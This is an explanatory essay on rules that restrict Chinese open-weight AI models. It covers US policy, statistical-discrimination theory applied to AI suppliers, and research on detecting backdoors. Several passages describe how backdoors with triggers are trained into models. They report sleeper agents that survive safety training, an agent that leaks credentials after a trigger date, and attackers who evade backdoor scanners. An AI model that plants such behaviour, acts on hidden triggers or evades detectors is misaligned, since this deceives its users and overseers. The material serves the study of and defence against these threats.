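# National origin as a reason to distrust AI models whose behaviour cannot be verified

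## Open-weight models, hidden behaviour and rules based on origin

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numerical values produced by training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Chinese companies make many of the most widely used ones. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* put the Chinese share of the text passing through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for access to models, at roughly 61% in mid-2026. No current test can show that a model is free of deliberately hidden harmful behaviour, so some governments and firms go by the developer's country, and in practice the country at issue is China. A rule that accepts, restricts or rejects a model on that basis is an origin rule.

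### Weights, releases and derivative models

A language model is a very large calculation that converts text into numbers, combines them with billions of stored values called weights, and produces a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next. Engineers do not write the weights by hand. During training, a computer compares the model's output with real text, or scores its answers, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the result. After enough repetitions, the weights hold everything the model can do, but a person who opens the file sees only unlabelled numbers.

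Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on servers they control, and customers send in text and receive replies. An open-weight release gives users the weights themselves. As Stanford HAI explains alongside its brief *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), users can then run the model on their own computers, study how it works and adapt it to their needs. They usually do not receive the training data or a full record of the training. A developer can also publish weights and run a hosted service, which is an app or interface to a model running on the developer's own servers. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou whose R1 model startled investors in January 2025, does both, and much of the confusion about its products comes from this.

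Customers want these models partly for their low price and partly for independence from the supplier, since no government can recall a file already stored on a customer's own disks. According to the National Law Review, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to suspend foreign access to its two newest models, and customers in most of the world lost access to the more widely available one for nearly three weeks.

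Anyone who has a model's weights can also train them further to make a derivative model. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI, according to *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV. Alibaba's Qwen models are the base of roughly 40% of new derivatives on Hugging Face, the main public library of models, according to the National Law Review. In a joint report of November 2026, the House Committee on Homeland Security and the House select committee on China objected that companies can adapt and rename such models and pass them into other products without disclosing their origin. A rule based on origin therefore has to specify how many steps of further training, by how many other companies, a Chinese model must go through before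 it no longer counts as Chinese.

### Backdoors and triggers

A backdoor is harmful behaviour that someone deliberately trains into a model and that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. The trigger may be a word, a date, a user or a situation. Suppose a coding assistant writes sound code unless the file names a certain defence contractor, in which case it leaves an exploitable flaw. To produce this behaviour, a saboteur would train the model on many ordinary files followed by sound code and some files naming the contractor followed by flawed code. Training then adjusts the weights to fit both patterns. On any test that omits the name, the assistant performs as well as one without the backdoor.

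Antivirus software is little help against this kind of backdoor because it searches for malicious code. The backdoor has no code of its own and is spread across the same weights the model uses for its useful work.

The saboteur may also be someone other than the developer. An employee might act alone, an outsider might plant doctored text where the developer will collect it for training, or another company might add a backdoor while making a derivative of the model. The developer's country is evidence about the developer and the state that can put pressure on it, but it is much weaker evidence about an outsider or a company that later modifies the model.

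### Four risks with different remedies

"The risk of Chinese AI" covers at least four different risks, though public debate tends to treat them as one. The two obvious precautions, running the weights on one's own servers and adopting an origin rule at home, affect these risks differently.

Text typed into DeepSeek's app goes to DeepSeek. South Korea's intelligence agency warned in February 2025 that the service also collected keyboard input patterns, which could identify individuals, and sent data to Chinese servers (PYMNTS, *Commerce Department Bans Use of DeepSeek on Government Devices*). Running the weights on one's own servers removes this risk, since the text never reaches the developer. An origin rule removes it too, but so does a narrower rule against only the app and website. In Global Security Mag's *DHS bans DeepSeek AI products across federal civilian agencies* (2026), the head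 of the security firm BreachLock said that a commercial product built on DeepSeek's technology would send queries through the same infrastructure as DeepSeek's own service. That is true only if the vendor calls DeepSeek's servers instead of running the weights itself.

**Hidden behaviour in the weights.** Self-hosting does not protect against a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the model file itself. Cutting the server off from the internet would stop a model from sending documents out, but the coding assistant described above would still write flawed code, and engineers would still move that code to wherever they meant to use it. An origin rule would keep the suspect model out of the buyer's systems, provided that the rule also covers models derived from it. A proxy, an easily observed trait that stands in for a hidden one, is also most needed here, because the buyer cannot observe the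 backdoor.

**Openly visible bias or censorship.** A model might refuse questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square killings, or present Beijing's position on Taiwan as settled fact. The House committees also had a broader concern, that a company adopting a model brings in its developers' "priorities, assumptions, and choices". Self-hosting removes any filter in the developer's app, but slant in the weights remains until someone trains it out, which an open release permits. An origin rule would exclude such models, but a buyer can find this fault by asking the model the relevant questions, so knowing the developer's country adds little. The answers hardly matter for a model that sorts invoices.

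**Misuse by third parties.** Other people can use a capable model to cause harm, and the example American legislators now cite is the 2026 breaches of South Korean banks. Between late September and early October, an attacker broke into several financial institutions and stole customer data. The American security firm CrowdStrike reported that the attacker used ARTEX, an open-source tool developed in China that uses language models to break into computer systems (The Korea Times, *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, 2026). The attacker ran it mainly on DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash model, with help from GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and Grok 4.6, an American one. The attacker got in through peripheral systems, including a loan-inquiry service for brokers. By late October, Korea JoongAng Daily had counted 43,246 affected customers at Yegaram Savings Bank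 and 25,729 at Shinhan Bank (*Hacks spread from banks to brokerage, asset manager and crypto exchange*).

The attacker has not been identified. CrowdStrike judged with moderate confidence that the attacker was a financially motivated Chinese speaker, partly because the tool was Chinese. In The Korea Times' *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis* (2026), Lim Jong-in, a professor of information security at Korea University, cautioned against inferring that the attacker was Chinese from the use of a Chinese tool, since anyone can download and modify such models. It is also unclear how much of the work AI did. Mint's *South Korea bank hacks* reported that, as of early October, the authorities had not established that AI carried out the attacks.

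Nothing in these accounts suggests that the banks' own choice of model played any part. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries had blocked DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times in *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). If every bank in the country had done the same, the attacker could still have used DeepSeek. Self-hosting does not protect the victim of such an attack, and it can help the attacker, who escapes the developer's monitoring and can remove the model's safeguards. The House committees put the cost of removing them from the newest model of Zhipu, the Chinese maker of GLM, at a few thousand dollars of computing. CrowdStrike's reported findings do not establish whether the Korean attacker ran DeepSeek's weights or used its hosted service. If the attacker used the hosted service,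 the open release made no difference to these breaches. ARTEX can also connect to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the absence of Chinese models might have slowed the attacker without stopping the attack.

### The forms an origin rule takes

Device bans are the mildest form of origin-based rule. In March 2025, according to PYMNTS, the US Commerce Department emailed its staff telling them not to download, view or access any app or website tied to DeepSeek. That wording covers the hosted service but barely restricts use of the weights. It may not apply at all to an engineer who gets a copy of the weights from another source and runs it on an office server.

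A procurement exclusion goes further, because it governs what an agency buys and can cover other companies' products that use the model. The order on DeepSeek from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations", and agencies that want an exception must give a "compelling justification", according to CyberScoop's *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*. Parallel orders for defence and intelligence purchases are narrower in scope, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). All of these orders name one company rather than a country. But the DHS order works partly as an origin rule, because one of its stated reasons, the Chinese government's legal access to private companies' data, would apply to any developer in China. Its reach is still uneven.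 Reuters found in September 2026 that a US government website was running a model from Alibaba.

Sanctions and trade blacklists target the developer. They can forbid payments, contracts or exports, and a government can extend them to the cloud companies that host the developer's models. They are less effective at restricting a model that is free to download, because a user who gets a copy from a third party may never deal with the developer. Zhipu was already on the Commerce Department's Entity List, an export blacklist, when its newest weights became publicly available.

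A general ban would forbid private companies and individuals from using the models. It would have the widest coverage but be the hardest to enforce, because a derivative can easily circulate under another name. Governments can also discourage use without forbidding it. In The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Dean W. Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, described how to do this by creating enough regulatory risk that "every regulated enterprise backs off", but not so much that the large cloud companies stop serving the models.

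### US policy from January 2025 to December 2026

The first American restrictions came within weeks of the release of DeepSeek's R1. The Defense Information Systems Agency blocked the company's products in January 2025, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*. On 7 February a Democrat and a Republican in the House introduced the No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). New York, Virginia and Texas had their own device bans by the time of the Commerce Department's email in March. In April the New York Times reported that the administration was considering a ban on any use of DeepSeek by Americans, according to ITPro's *Reports: White House mulling DeepSeek ban amid investigation*. No such ban followed. That summer the Commerce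 Department drafted rules to protect domestic supply chains from Chinese open models, but advisers who preferred lighter regulation blocked them, according to The Decoder, which cited Axios. BOL News' *Trump Bans DeepSeek AI for US Federal Agencies* dates Congress's restriction of DeepSeek on intelligence agencies' systems to December 2025.

The proposal for much broader measures returned in July 2026. On 16 July, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which matched leading American models in several areas. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means training its own model on Fable's outputs, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions the same day. Senior officials then spent weeks debating sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers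 of open models, according to New York Times reporting described in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. In late July the White House reportedly leaned towards banning particular models rather than imposing a blanket ban, as The Decoder noted in *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.

American companies were divided. According to the Times, executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta organised against restrictions, while OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for them on security grounds, although OpenAI had signed an open letter against regulating open-weight models. Both sides had money at stake. The administration set the measures aside in early August and turned to making American models more competitive. On 4 August it also told leading American laboratories that Chinese open-weight models would not face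 government testing under its new voluntary safety framework, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*.

The retreat did not extend to the government's own purchases. DHS had by then signed its order on DeepSeek, which became public only on 19 October. IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) dates the order to 24 July, while CyberScoop gives 26 June. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory on "industrial-scale distillation campaigns", in which they accused six Chinese developers of copying American models. The accusation concerns how the developers obtained their models' abilities. Whether a model was copied does not establish whether it contains backdoors.

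In November the House committees published their report, and Reuters reported that officials were discussing a milder step, requiring companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in customer service, to disclose on their websites which Chinese models they use. Reuters added that officials had so far stopped short of restricting Chinese AI companies, which was accurate for the private market but leaves out the exclusion of DeepSeek from federal purchasing. The elections that month gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress. Meanwhile, legislators were trying to attach China measures to the year-end defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) explains that these measures concerned exports of American chips. They would limit what Chinese developers can buy but not determine which models Americans may run. At the start of December 2026,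 private companies in the United States faced no general ban on Chinese open-weight models.

### The question

Buyers can address two of the four risks without judging the developer's country. They can host the model themselves to avoid sending data to a hosted service, and they can test for visible bias. The third risk, misuse by third parties, is serious, but a rule about one's own purchases has almost no effect on it. The fourth is hidden behaviour. Since a buyer cannot rule it out, the question is whether the developer's country is good enough evidence to act on, and for which decisions.

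What counts as "good enough" depends on how much more likely a backdoor is in a model from one country than in the model the buyer would otherwise use, how much harm the backdoor could do in the intended use, and what the buyer would give up by choosing the alternative. These factors differ widely between a defence ministry choosing a model to write code for its networks and a small company choosing one to draft advertisements, but a legislature that imposes a general ban decides for both.

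## Statistical discrimination and how it applies to technology suppliers

Economists developed the theory of statistical discrimination, or judging individuals by their group, to explain why employers paid Black workers and women less than white men. A buyer of AI models is in much the same position as those employers. The trait that matters is hidden and the tests for it are imperfect, but the supplier's country is easy to find out.

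### Prejudice and group averages

Gary Becker opened the subject with *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957), which treats prejudice as a taste that people will pay to satisfy. In the economist Robert Marks's restatement of Becker's discrimination coefficient, d, an employer who dislikes a group acts as if its members cost 1 + d times their actual wage. If d is 0.2, a worker who asks for $100 seems to cost $120, and the employer will pay anyone else up to $120 for the same work. Becker noted in 1993, as quoted by the National Science and Technology Medals Foundation, that the employer loses money by doing this. Competition should therefore reduce prejudice, because other firms can hire the rejected workers for less, but it may not eliminate it. Lang and Lehmann (2011), in *Racial Discrimination in the Labor Market*, report that when workers have to search for jobs, wage gaps can arise even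 if strong prejudice is not widespread.

In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow showed that employers can treat groups unequally without disliking any of them. In their models, employers care only about productivity but cannot observe it, so they use race or sex as a proxy. Fang and Moro (2010), in *Theories of Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action*, call this statistical discrimination and note that Phelps and Arrow explained it differently, though economists often cite them together. Phelps assumed that the groups already differ, either in their average productivity or in how well a test measures it, while Arrow explained how groups that start out the same could come to differ.

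### How a noisy test gives weight to the group

*Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) sets out Phelps's model in a simple form. An employer sees a test score, y, and wants to know true quality, q. The score is true quality plus an error, u, so y = q + u. Quality is normally distributed around the group's mean, μ. The error is normally distributed around zero and is unrelated to quality.

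When someone scores above the group's mean, part of the excess usually reflects quality and part reflects luck. The employer needs to know how large the first part is on average. Statisticians find it by dividing the covariance of quality and score, which measures how far the two move together, by the variance of the scores, which measures how widely they spread. Because the error has no connection with quality, the covariance is just the variance of quality. The result is

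γ = Var(q) / (Var(q) + Var(u)).

The best estimate starts at the group's mean and moves the fraction γ of the way towards the score. That is μ + γ(y − μ), which rearranges to

estimate = γy + (1 − γ)μ.

In a simple example, two groups of suppliers have mean quality of 60 and 70, with a variance of 100 in each group, and one supplier from each scores 80 on a test. If the variance of the test's error is also 100, γ is one half and the estimates are 70 and 75. If the error variance is 900, γ is one tenth and the estimates are 62 and 71. The gap between the estimates grows from 5 points to 9, even though the scores are the same. To match the estimate of 71, the supplier from the weaker group would need a score of 170.

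The effect on decisions is even larger. The last two columns below show how many suppliers a buyer would accept if it required an estimated quality of at least 65.

| Variance of test error | Weight on the test (γ) | Estimates for a score of 80 | Accepted, group mean 60 | Accepted, group mean 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 and 80 | 31% | 69% |
| 100 | 0.5 | 70 and 75 | 24% | 76% |
| 900 | 0.1 | 62 and 71 | 6% | 94% |

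A perfect test would admit the 31% of the weaker group that are good enough, while the noisiest test admits 6%. The buyer in the bottom row examines every supplier individually but still comes close to applying an origin rule.

Aigner and Cain added that a group can be paid less even when its average ability is no lower. The remaining error in an estimate has variance Var(q)(1 − γ), so a noisier test leaves the employer less certain, and a cautious employer pays the worker less because of that uncertainty. They doubted that this discount could be large. Big firms can spread the risk over many workers, bolder employers can bid for workers whom cautious ones undervalue, and a large discount would give someone a reason to design a better test. The argument about spreading risk is weaker for AI models, since one backdoor in a popular model could simultaneously harm all the systems that use it.

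A backdoor is either present or absent, so a bell curve fits it only loosely. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, use a formula for yes-or-no traits. If π is the share of a group that is sound, the probability that a member with a given test result is sound is

1 / (1 + φ(1 − π)/π),

where φ is the chance of that result from an unsound member divided by its chance from a sound one. If backdoored models pass a test as often as clean ones, φ is 1 and the answer is simply π. With invented figures, suppose 5% of one group's models and 1% of another's contain a backdoor. A pass on that useless test leaves the risks at 5% and 1%. If backdoored models passed only half as often as clean ones, a pass would cut the risks to about 2.6% and 0.5%.

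### Self-fulfilling beliefs and false ones

According to Fang and Moro, Arrow's account requires that employers can see a worker's group for free, must pay to discover the worker's productivity, and already hold some belief about each group. Coate and Loury show how such a belief can be self-fulfilling. In their model, workers decide whether to pay for training before they meet an employer. An employer who expects few trained workers in a group demands a higher test score from its members. Training then benefits them less, so fewer pay for it, which confirms the employer's belief. An origin rule might similarly reduce what a Chinese developer gains by proving its models safe.

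Employers may also be wrong about the averages. Aigner and Cain thought such mistakes unlikely to last, because a firm that overpays one group will do worse than competitors that judge better. Bohren, Haggag and colleagues (2019), in *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination*, argue that economists have accepted this reasoning too easily. They reviewed 105 empirical papers on discrimination from ten leading journals and found that only seven tested whether the decision-makers' beliefs were accurate.

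In one experiment, researchers had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 mathematics questions, then recruited 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 workers' profiles, which listed nationality, sex and age but no scores, and named the most they would pay to hire each worker. The employers offered Americans less than Indians, although the two nationalities had scored equally well. They told the researchers that they expected Americans to do much worse, and after seeing the true averages, they adjusted their later offers to better reflect them. A researcher who assumed that the employers had known the true averages from the start would have wrongly concluded that they disliked Americans.

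Those employers could correct their error because someone had marked the tests. Bohren and colleagues point out that false beliefs can persist where decisions produce little feedback. Buyers of AI models get little feedback about hidden behaviour. A buyer that rejects all Chinese models never learns how they would have behaved, and one that adopts a Chinese model may not find out either, because a backdoor can stay inactive until its trigger appears. Competition also does little to correct a government department's mistakes, because the department does not lose customers to another with better judgment.

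### Does the theory fit AI suppliers?

A buyer is right to use the developer's country in this way only if models from that country are more likely to contain a backdoor than the model the buyer would otherwise use. The main reason to expect a difference is state compulsion, since Beijing may be able to force a developer in China to do what a developer elsewhere could refuse. But a government can have that power without using it, or can use it to obtain customer data and leave the weights alone. The legal power is therefore a reason to estimate a higher chance of a backdoor, but it doesn't establish how much higher.

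The test also has to be noisy, and current backdoor tests are very noisy. The formula is too generous to them in assuming that the error is unrelated to quality, since a saboteur tries to make a bad model score well. Aigner and Cain note that a test which marks down a whole group by a constant amount does little harm, because the employer can add the amount back. A buyer cannot correct for deception in this way unless it already knows which developers are deceiving it. This problem applies to saboteurs in every country, so a good test result is weaker evidence for an American model too.

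The argument about cautious employers requires buyers to be more uncertain about Chinese models than about the alternatives, which is less clear. A buyer in Ohio may know little about the owners and staff of a company in Hangzhou, and would struggle to sue it. But if the company's model is open-weight, the buyer can examine its weights directly, and cannot do this with a closed American model.

The believed average must also be accurate. A buyer can easily get it wrong by treating every report of censorship or copying as evidence of sabotage. It can also average over the wrong group. Bohren and colleagues give the example of an employer who is right about two populations but does not realise that the stronger members of one are more likely to apply. Similarly, foreign companies mostly consider a few famous Chinese developers, which have a large international business to lose but whose reach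 also makes them more useful to an intelligence service. An average for all Chinese technology firms could therefore be too high or too low for these developers.

Finally, country should give the buyer information that a more specific trait does not. Macmillan's *How Bad Is Labor Market Discrimination, or Can Lakisha Catch a Break?*, a textbook chapter, observes that employers tend to develop finer ways of judging applicants, which gradually replace the crudest group judgments. For a model, the finer traits include who owns the developer, whether it has military contracts, what its record is, and who has modified the weights since release.

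The earlier example shows how such a trait can change a buyer's estimates. Suppose that a quarter of the suppliers in the weaker group have military contracts and average 45, while the rest average 65. The group's mean is still 60, and if quality has a variance of 25 within each part, the overall variance is still 100. With the noisiest test, a supplier that scores 80 now gets an estimate of about 46 if it has military contracts and about 65 if it does not. A buyer who knew only the country would estimate both at 62. The supplier without contracts is still below its foreign rival's 71, so country still helps predict quality, but much less than before.

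Defenders of a rule based on country can reasonably reply that if the state can compel any firm in its territory, a private company with no military contracts may be as exposed as one that has them. They can add that a firm can hide an owner or a contract more easily than where its engineers work. Both points depend on facts about China. If compulsion falls mainly on firms with particular owners or contracts, a buyer should use those traits wherever it can verify them. But if any firm may receive a secret order, country remains informative even after the buyer has checked everything else.

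### Companies and people

An accurate estimate may still be wrong to act on. Aigner and Cain observed that paying people according to their expected productivity is not necessarily good social policy. They also showed that when group averages differ and the test is imperfect, an able worker from the group with the lower average does worse than an equally able worker from the other group. They called this inequality "profoundly disturbing". Among suppliers whose true quality is 80, the better of the two imperfect tests above would give an average estimate of 70 to those from the weaker group and 75 to those from the other.

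Much of what is disturbing about statistical discrimination is specific to people. An employer who rejects someone because of ancestry insults them as well as denying them a job, over a trait they did nothing to acquire. A company has no dignity to injure. It also has some choice of country, and Fang and Moro note that group traits can sometimes be chosen. That choice is limited, since a developer with its staff, customers and founders in China cannot simply move to Canada. But unlike ancestry, the place where a company operates affects which government can give it orders.

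Aigner and Cain attribute differences in average ability between groups largely to earlier discrimination, in schooling for example, so an employer who acts on those differences makes an old injustice worse. Suspicion of Chinese developers, however, rests mainly on their government's powers, and earlier unfair treatment by foreign buyers did not create those powers.

Statistical discrimination is unfair to an honest firm, as it is to an honest person. A developer that has never planted a backdoor, and would resist an order to do so, loses business because of what its government might demand. This also harms its employees, its investors and customers who wanted its model. Societies accept similar harms when they apply sanctions or bar firms from sensitive contracts because of who owns them. The unfairness does not entitle the firm to the contract, but it gives the buyer a reason to keep the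 restriction narrow and to consider evidence about the particular firm.

An institution can also go on discriminating when nobody in it is making a new judgment. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022) recounts a complaint by the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager that economists overlook this institutional discrimination. It could happen with suppliers if other agencies copy one agency's list of banned countries into their forms, contractors then copy it into their checklists, and officials apply it to uses the first agency never considered.

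The objections to statistical discrimination apply in full when suspicion extends from companies to people of Chinese descent. An investor might avoid an American start-up because its founder was born in Shanghai, or a laboratory might keep an engineer off a project because of her surname. The argument for an origin rule supports neither decision, because it rests on Beijing's power over companies in its territory, and an American citizen in California is outside that territory. The Chinese government can put pressure on people through relatives who still live in China, but whether this is a risk depends on a person's circumstances. It does not apply to everyone with Chinese ancestry, and it can apply to people with none. An employer also has far better evidence about an engineer than a buyer has about a model with billions of weights, because it can interview her, speak to former colleagues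 and review her work. It can also limit her access.

People have confused the two kinds of suspicion before. From 2018 to 2022, the US Justice Department pursued economic espionage through its China Initiative. When the department ended it, the official responsible acknowledged that it had contributed to a perception that prosecutors treated people with ties to China differently. Two cases can show whether an origin rule also confuses the two. The rule should cover a developer in Shenzhen whose founders are French, but not a developer in California whose founders are Chinese Americans.

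### Telling an accurate estimate from prejudice or commercial interest

The late economist William Spriggs objected to the whole concept of statistical discrimination. Quartz reported that he thought it let racism into economic theory by presenting bigoted beliefs as the product of observation. Officials could misuse the concept in the same way by calling a dislike of China a risk estimate. Their decision alone would not expose them, since Bohren and colleagues prove that many combinations of belief and preference lead to the same pattern of acceptances and refusals.

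Commercial interest may also motivate discrimination. *The Law and Economics of Antidiscrimination Law* (Donohue, 2005) separates discrimination based on animus and on statistics from cartel exploitation, in which a group gains by shutting others out. Becker's prejudiced employer gives up profit to discriminate, whereas an American developer that persuades the US government to exclude Chinese models may gain their customers. Other companies, such as cloud providers that earn money by hosting the models, have a financial interest in keeping them available. A claim about risk from a company with a financial stake on either side may be true, but it is weak evidence by itself.

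An agency that restricts Chinese models could provide better evidence by writing down how likely it thinks a backdoor is in the model it is rejecting and in the substitute, and why. If the two estimates are too close to justify the restriction, something else is motivating it. If they are far apart, outsiders can compare them with the record of what has happened. Bohren and colleagues stress that only data on real outcomes can show whether stated beliefs are accurate. Even accurate estimates might reflect a difference in risk that exclusion helped to create, as in Coate and Loury's model.

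Another approach is to give buyers more information and see whether their decisions change. Bohren and colleagues show that extra signals of the same kind can separate preference from belief. Ten independent tests, each with an error variance of 900, are together as informative as one with a variance of 90. They would shrink the gap between the two suppliers in the example from 9 points to less than 5. A buyer concerned only with quality would then treat the suppliers more alike, while a prejudiced buyer would still avoid the one it dislikes. This works poorly for backdoors, because ten tests that all omit the trigger are little more informative than one. Evidence of a different sort, such as a verified change of ownership or proof that a firm resisted a government order, would be more revealing. If a buyer cannot name any finding that would change its policy, it is probably not acting on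 an estimate.

The rule's coverage is easier to observe. If the motive is security, restrictions should be tightest where hidden behaviour could do the most damage, and should cover models from other countries that pose a similar risk. If the motive is commercial protection, restrictions would more likely bar Chinese models from cheap, harmless work in which they are winning customers. It would be hard to defend on security grounds a rule that stopped a bakery from using Qwen to write its advertisements but let a defence contractor use a renamed derivative of the same model to write software.

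## What tests of a model can and cannot show

The better a buyer can test a model, the less its developer's country matters. Current tests find many of the backdoors that researchers plant in small models for practice, but can fail completely against a saboteur who has prepared for the tests. None of the studies below found a deliberate backdoor in a Chinese developer's model. Several found that Chinese models behave differently from American ones, and the reasons affect how much weight a buyer should give to origin.

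### Why having the weights is not enough

A company that downloads a model has every number that determines its behaviour, but it cannot feasibly test every input that might trigger hidden behaviour. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 words and word fragments. A trigger made of three of these could be any of 125 trillion sequences, and a tester who tried a million every second would need about four years to get through them. For a trigger made of five, the time is about ten billion years. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) warn that a trigger can also be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, rather than a fixed phrase.

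Collecting random output from the model is not much better. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers generated 512 texts without a prompt from a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one text was related to the backdoor.

The search is somewhat easier than these figures suggest, because a backdoor may respond to more than its intended trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that alternative trigger words also drew harmful answers from backdoored models. But a saboteur has good reason to keep the trigger narrow, since ordinary users would otherwise set it off by accident and expose it.

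An engineer could look inside the model instead of guessing at inputs, but it is hard to infer behaviour from the numbers there. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models in which a fixed trigger made the text switch from English to French or German. The researchers broke the models' internal activity down into simpler patterns, called features, and some features distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Yet the features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the language switch. The researchers also knew the trigger and the hidden behaviour from the start, whereas someone auditing a downloaded model knows neither.

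The training data would help an auditor look for sabotage, because it would contain the saboteur's doctored examples. The auditor could search for files that name a particular defence contractor and check the code in them. DeepSeek, like most developers, did not release this data with R1, though it described the training in unusual detail, as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out. Even a full release would not rule out sabotage, because a dishonest developer could remove the doctored examples before publishing the rest. Reese and colleagues also consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models that go into a modern AI system.

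### Sleeper agents

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested whether ordinary safety training would remove a backdoor. They built models that produced harmful text in response to cues such as the stated year, and the behaviour survived the training, according to *SilentCall* (2026). *Models don’t have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026) says such behaviour can survive further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers) and adversarial training (which uses inputs chosen to provoke bad ones).

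This is a warning to any company that plans to adapt a Chinese model and assumes that its own training will remove any backdoors. Anthropic planted the backdoors itself, so this isn't evidence that any developer has released a backdoored model.

*SilentCall* applied the same idea to an agent, an AI system that can operate other software. When the system date was in 2026, the agent did what the user asked and also sent out login credentials. A buyer who tested it in 2025, with the correct date, would have seen nothing wrong.

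Specialised methods have done better than ordinary safety training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes targeted latent adversarial training, which improved the removal of backdoors even when the defenders did not know the trigger. It also describes probes, simple tools that use a model's internal activity to detect when a sleeper agent is about to misbehave. These scored above 99% on a common measure of accuracy, on which 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. Such a probe reacts when the trigger arrives, so it could stop a backdoored agent in the middle of a task but could not show a buyer beforehand that the agent was safe.

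### How well detectors work

Microsoft's *Trigger in the Haystack* scanner relies on models' tendency to memorise parts of their training data. It tries to extract the doctored examples from the model, looks for fragments that recur, and ranks them as possible triggers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In tests on six models whose hidden behaviour was insecure code, which can take many forms, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all of them.

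That is a good result on a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would clear 13 clean models in a row about one time in twenty. The largest model in the evaluation had 14 billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion. The scanner may also miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

A newer method reads the weights without running the model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), researchers tried it on two small models that they had backdoored in the ordinary way, and it identified part of the trigger in all 14 cases. When they then acted as an attacker who knew how the scanner worked, the scanner failed in all 16 cases, and the attacker gave up nothing to evade it. The weights still contained traces of the trigger, so a better scanner might recover it, but the researchers left that problem unsolved.

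Detection power, the probability that a test finds a backdoor that is present, therefore fell from 100% to zero when the attacker prepared for the test. No single figure for a scanner applies to every threat. An outsider who carelessly doctors a derivative model may resemble the attacker in the 14 cases. A state that compels a developer to plant a backdoor can read the published research, and should resemble the attacker in the 16. The developer also has an advantage over the outsider, because a buyer can compare a doctored derivative with the clean original but has nothing comparable for the developer's own model. Tests are therefore least reassuring about backdoors planted by a developer under state pressure, which are the risk an origin rule is meant to address.

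The largest blind exercise in this field was run under TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence community's research agency launched in 2019. Teams wrote software to detect backdoors, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran it on models that it had held back. According to Reese and colleagues, four teams achieved perfect scores on one set of language models, in which every backdoor worked more than 95% of the time. The evaluators then tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. Performance varied widely, and the worst result was close to chance. A similar change had made little difference in an earlier round with question-answering models, where the median score fell by less than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. A detector's results on one kind of model are therefore a poor guide to how it will perform on another.

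The performance of the programme's probes also depended on such details. Their average score was 0.998 when training placed the hidden response immediately after the trigger, and 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text. Methods that search for the trigger did better on large models than methods that examine the weights for statistical oddities, but need much more computing. Reese and colleagues conclude that today's large language models make traditional detection methods obsolete. They also report that nobody can yet remove a backdoor and be certain the model is clean.

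Some of the published evidence is much more limited than TrojAI's. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) tested a single model with a known trigger, using 40 responses to five prompts. A high score in such a test indicates an idea is worth pursuing, but a procurement office could not rely on it.

Nearly all these experiments use models that researchers sabotaged themselves. But Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* reports that HiddenLayer, an AI security firm, analysed a real Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1, and found no evidence of backdoors or vulnerabilities specific to its country of origin.

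HiddenLayer describes its work on R1 as a study of the model's architecture and ancestry, intended partly to help companies spot copies that their staff had installed without permission. In one published analysis, it mapped the sequence of calculations in a smaller version of R1, built on a Qwen model, and found it very similar to that of other open models. This method could reveal a component added to the model, but not a backdoor introduced through training, which leaves the architecture unchanged.

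### Code that gets worse for some users

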